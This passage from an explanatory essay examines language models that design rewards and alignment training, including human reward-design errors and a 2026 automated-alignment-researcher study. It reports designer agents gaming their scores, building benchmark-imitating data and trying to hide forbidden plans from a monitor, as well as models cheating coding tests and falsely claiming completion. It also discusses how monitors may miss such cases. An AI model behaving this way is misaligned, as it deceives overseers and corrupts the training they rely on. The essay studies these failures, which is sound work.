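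He told GPT-3 that Garry Kasparov had made a poor queen move. In one version, Kasparov was playing the computer Deep Blue for $700,000, and GPT-3 answered that Kasparov definitely wanted to win. In the other, he was playing his young daughter to encourage her, and GPT-3 answered that he probably cared more about her enjoying the game. A designer model could use context in the same way, for example by reading "quickly and safely" differently for an ambulance and a pizza van.

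These were a few informal trials, and Armstrong adds two caveats. The first is that a model's words have to refer to the same things as ours. The second is that nobody has defined a concept such as "flourishing" for every future situation, so the model would have to extend it as people would.

A reader who repeated the chess prompts got results that support the relocation claim. A version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained with human feedback gave the same sensible answers, but the original version gave a wide range of unhelpful ones. The reader pointed out that OpenAI could have used different people's feedback or asked them for different things. If so, a model's good sense about context partly reflects its developer's earlier decisions, which the person writing an instruction never sees.

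Other readers argued about whether an agent could distort the meaning of its goal. "Ensure human flourishing" becomes much easier to achieve if the meaning of "flourishing" can change. One reader replied that this could happen only if the system pursuing the goal also controlled the system interpreting the words. Another objected that a separate agent could still fool the interpreter. The danger is therefore greater when a language model judges each answer than when it writes reward code in advance, because an agent can't persuade code to reinterpret the goal. The agent can still find cases where the code is wrong.

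A model can also hold the right view and write the wrong reward, as GPT-3.5 did with the person and the ten vases. One easy test is to ask the designer model to compare whole outcomes, then check whether its answers agree with the totals under its own reward. This would have exposed the vase problem, but it wouldn't expose a false belief that also affects the comparisons, or a model that misreports what it knows.

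### Reading a reward instead of a model

Unlike a model's values, reward code is something a person can read and change. A reviewer who finds that the code sets the penalty for a near-miss at only five minutes can raise it to 30 without knowing whether the model misread the instruction, gives little weight to safety or picked a number at random. Writing the reward as code therefore moves part of the alignment problem back out of the model.

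One of Barnett's commenters pointed out that developers can also read every number inside a language model, but another replied that they don't understand how those numbers produce the model's answers. Reading a short reward function comes much closer to understanding it.

The advantage of being able to read a reward shrinks as the reward gains terms. A reward with five terms has 10 pairs of terms that might interact badly, and one with 12 terms, like GPT-5's reward for pushing a box, has 66. Practitioners found it hard to predict which of two much simpler rewards would train the better agent. Rubrics are readable too, but a person who reads the criteria still doesn't know how the judging model will apply them. When the reward is a neural network, there may be no code or criteria for a person to read.

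Reading the reward code also helps only if the reviewer knows what it should contain. A reviewer can easily question an unusual weight, but nothing in the code indicates that a term is missing. Inspection is therefore better at catching strange additions by the designer model than at catching omissions the reviewer would also have made.

### Human designers also misspecify rewards

The alignment problem already existed when people, rather than language models, designed rewards. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, a 2023 study by Booth, Knox and colleagues, tested how well people design them. The researchers gave 30 people with reinforcement-learning experience an hour to train an agent in a small grid game with food in one corner and water in another. The agent was supposed to spend as many steps as possible not hungry, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and it had a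 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

Booth and colleagues then calculated whether the best policy under each reward did as well at the real task as the best policy under a reward just for not being hungry. The table shows the results.

| What the participants did | Share |
|---|---|
| Wrote a reward that worked with food and water in adjacent corners | 83% |
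| Wrote a reward that also worked with them as far apart as possible | 47% |
| Ranked the four states by how good each one seemed | 83% |
| Mentioned that rewards add up over time | 30% |
| Added shaping, although the algorithms could learn without it | 97% |

So 53% of the rewards failed to encode the task, in a game with only four numbers to choose.

One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, which earns 0.3 at every step, even though the ranking of the four states looks sensible. If the food is nine steps away, the agent has only a 39% chance of reaching it before getting thirsty. On a lucky trip, it walks there without getting thirsty (9 × 0.3 = 2.7), eats for about ten steps (10) and walks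 back hungry and thirsty (−9). It earns about 3.7 points in 28 steps, compared with 8.4 for staying at the water.

Haiku made the same kind of mistake when it rewarded the DoorKey agent for every step forward. Both the person and the model set the reward for each moment separately, without accounting for how the rewards add up. Since a person made this kind of mistake too, finding it in a model's reward is weak evidence of a misconception specific to models.

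The participants were mostly students and had only an hour, so experienced engineers with more time might do better. But real tasks are much harder than this game. Booth and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of autonomous driving work by Knox and colleagues, in which every publication surveyed reported trial-and-error reward design. *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a set of teaching slides by Knox, lists shaping, trial-and-error design and discounting as separate sources of misalignment in rewards.

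#### What a fair comparison would require

Booth and colleagues also found that a reward's performance depends heavily on how the agent learns. They trained agents on 5,196 rewards for the grid game and ranked the rewards by the agents' results. When they lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.07 with the old one. Ignoring ties, a reward that beat another at 0.99 also beat it at 0.8 only a little more than half the time.

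Twenty-two participants tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layout. Fifteen of them had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. Eureka's wins over human-written rewards may therefore partly reflect the learning algorithm and its settings, as may the results of any other comparison between human and model designers. A better test would give people and designer models the same instructions, variables and number of attempts, train agents with several algorithms, and check separately whether each reward encodes the task.

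The human results weaken the relocation claim as an objection specific to language models. An engineer who writes a reward for an employer also fills gaps in the instruction using beliefs about what people want, and those beliefs are based on imperfect evidence. By the same four steps, the alignment problem had already moved to the engineer. To show that a designer model makes things worse, a critic has to add that the model makes more harmful errors, that people find them harder to catch, or that they spread further.

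### One designer model, many agents

Models seem to compare worst with human designers in how widely a single mistake can spread. Suppose 100 people independently design rewards for 100 companies, and each has a 10% chance of leaving out a certain safety term. About ten rewards will lack the term, and there will almost never be more than 20 such rewards. Now suppose all the companies use the same designer model, and there is a 10% chance that it has a blind spot that makes it omit the term every time. The expected number of faulty rewards is still ten, but either none or all 100 will lack the term.

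The second case is more dangerous if many simultaneous failures do more harm than the same number spread over time. Using several companies' models may not help much, given how similar their errors were in the tests described earlier. But someone who discovers the blind spot can fix it for every company at once, which nobody can do for 100 separate engineers.

Real designer models fall between these extremes. Many coding errors would differ between companies, as they did between Haiku's drafts. Defaults such as the shared preference for Nordic advice seem more likely to recur across companies, so agents trained by unrelated companies could end up with the same leaning.

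### Models that design alignment training

Some developers now use language models to design alignment training. Anthropic described several such projects in 2026. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presented an agent that works with little human help to reduce language models' safety failures, including political bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In April, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asked whether language models could help to align themselves. In the technical report, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and found that the agents outperformed human researchers.

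*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) gives the most detailed account. Its automated researchers were teams of agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each team tried to correct one of ten failures in a small open model, including deception, sycophancy, social bias and reward hacking. The agents designed whole training methods, including the objective and the data, so they had more freedom than a model that writes only a reward.

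1. Four agents survey the research literature on the failure.
2. Five others then work in parallel. Each proposes a method, writes a short paper describing it and submits the code to a monitor, which is also Claude Opus 4.8.
3. If the monitor approves, the method trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
4. A separate program scores the trained model on three to five benchmarks and rejects it if its general abilities have clearly declined.
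5. The agents see one another's results and try again, for up to 48 hours.

The score for each benchmark is the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closes:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect, has closed half the gap. The program combines the results across benchmarks with a geometric mean, which lowers the score when progress is uneven. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 63%, but the geometric mean is 43%. If the method makes no progress on one benchmark, its overall score is zero.

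The best methods reduced all ten failures and, according to Anthropic's summary, closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. They also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Models trained with these methods did better than the untrained models on almost every failure in Petri, an automated audit that uses simulated conversations to provoke bad behaviour.

#### The comparison with human researchers

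Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures, giving them up to eight hours each. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. For deception, Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap and human researchers 20%. But the 85% averages the best result from each automated run, while the 20% averages proposals from six people. Anthropic also says the best automated method for deception did only 20% better than the best human one.

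The people could submit an idea but couldn't test and revise it, while the agents tried about 150 methods and kept the one that scored highest. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods. The result is evidence about how well the agents search, but not about whether their values are better or worse than the researchers'.

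#### What people kept under their control

In this study, people decided what alignment meant by choosing the ten failures, the benchmarks and the tests of general ability. Claude had to improve scores that others had defined, much as GPT-4 had to raise a human-written fitness score in Eureka. The high scores are good evidence that a model can find training methods that work, but only indirect evidence about whether the alignment problem moves to the designer model.

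Chen and colleagues forbade the Claude agents from training the target model on answers from Claude or any stronger model, and 74% of the methods used text that the target had generated. Claude could therefore improve a model's measured alignment without giving it Claude's own answers. This counts against the view that a designer model can only reproduce its own alignment in the model it trains. However, Claude still selected the data and the objective, and through those choices it could have passed on preferences that the benchmarks don't measure.

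The improvement generalised when the agents optimised several benchmarks from different sources, but not when they optimised a single one. At least part of the result therefore depended on people choosing varied tests, not on the designer model's own idea of good behaviour.

The study was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, roughly those that people already know how to measure. Anthropic acknowledges that some failures are too rare or new to have a benchmark, and that it didn't measure political bias or test whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

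#### When the designer cheats

Chen and colleagues had a language model search all 1,601 attempts for cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed the suspicious ones and confirmed 39 cases, or 2.4% of attempts. In 26, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In ten, an agent built training data that imitated the format of a benchmark. In eight, an agent tried to hide a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Some cases fell into more than one group, and none produced a method that the study reported as its best.

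The study's clearest evidence that the alignment problem moves to the designer model is that some agents hacked their own score while designing the training, even though reward hacking was one of the failures they were supposed to correct. An agent that builds data to match a benchmark could make the target model look better without improving its behavior, so the designer's fault would carry over into the training.

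The true rate could be higher than 2.4%. If the monitoring caught only half the cases, the rate would be 4.9%. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitoring caught most of them, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

People also can't easily take over the reviewing. The agents produced more methods than a person could rerun to check, and for all ten failures, another language model rated the methods as increasingly complex as the search went on. The short papers make each method easier to understand, and a second monitor checks the papers against the code. But Claude both wrote and approved the methods, so a blind spot in Claude could affect both steps.

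A more direct test of whether the alignment problem moves to the designer would use two automated researchers with equal skill but a known difference in values, such as opposite political leanings. Each would correct the same failure in copies of the same target model, using benchmarks that don't measure politics. If the two sets of trained models then differed politically, the designers' values would have passed to them; if not, the restrictions on the designers would have worked, at least for that trait.

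### Whether each model passes the problem to the next

If an earlier model helped to train the designer model, the argument that the alignment problem moves to the designer also applies to that earlier model. The chain of models starts from text and judgements that people supplied, but it may keep growing for as long as each generation of models helps to train the next.

Chen and colleagues tested one step of such a chain. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct all ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. This early version had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not new training methods. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full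 training.

The result suggests that a designer model doesn't have to be more capable than the model it helps to align. The comparison somewhat favours Sonnet 5, because it optimised for the same audit that produced the final score, and the audit covered only ten failures. The early version had also received some training on alignment-relevant data. Sonnet 5's own values played a limited part, since people had again chosen the failures.

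A simple model shows what decides whether errors build up over many links. Suppose checks fail to remove a share k of the errors that a model inherits, and each generation adds new errors of size b:

next error = k × current error + b.

If k is below 1, the error settles at b/(1 − k). With b = 1, it settles at 2 when the checks remove half of the inherited error, and at 10 when they remove a tenth. If they remove nothing, the error grows by 1 in every generation. A single number can't describe all real errors, and k will differ from one kind to another. But the formula suggests that a regress need not be hopeless, because no generation has to be perfect as long as each one corrects a reasonable share of the error it inherits.

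In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute give reasons to expect k to be high for the errors that matter most. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people align the next and judge whether it is safe. They are concerned about *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much a good score on an honesty test reveals about a model's behaviour after release.

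They argue that people would miss more errors in the agents' research than in human research. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested. Shared training would also make different agents' errors more alike.

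Many scientific fields correct such mistakes over time, because later experiments expose them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment can't safely rely on this process, since developers might discover an overconfident safety judgement only after releasing a dangerous system. A mistaken reward for DoorKey wastes one training run, and developers can detect it from the low success rate, but a model trained by a mistaken reward to seem honest could pass every available test.

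Their argument is mostly theoretical, though they cite some evidence from developers' reports. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples. People can still catch many of these errors fairly easily. The August study avoided most of the difficulty by choosing failures that existing benchmarks already measure, and Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise.

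These problems can arise even if the designer model has no aims of its own. If it writes a bad reward because it has misunderstood something, better information or a second opinion can help. A model with hidden aims might instead write a reward that serves them and try to get it past the reviewers, and its knowledge of human values would then offer little protection.
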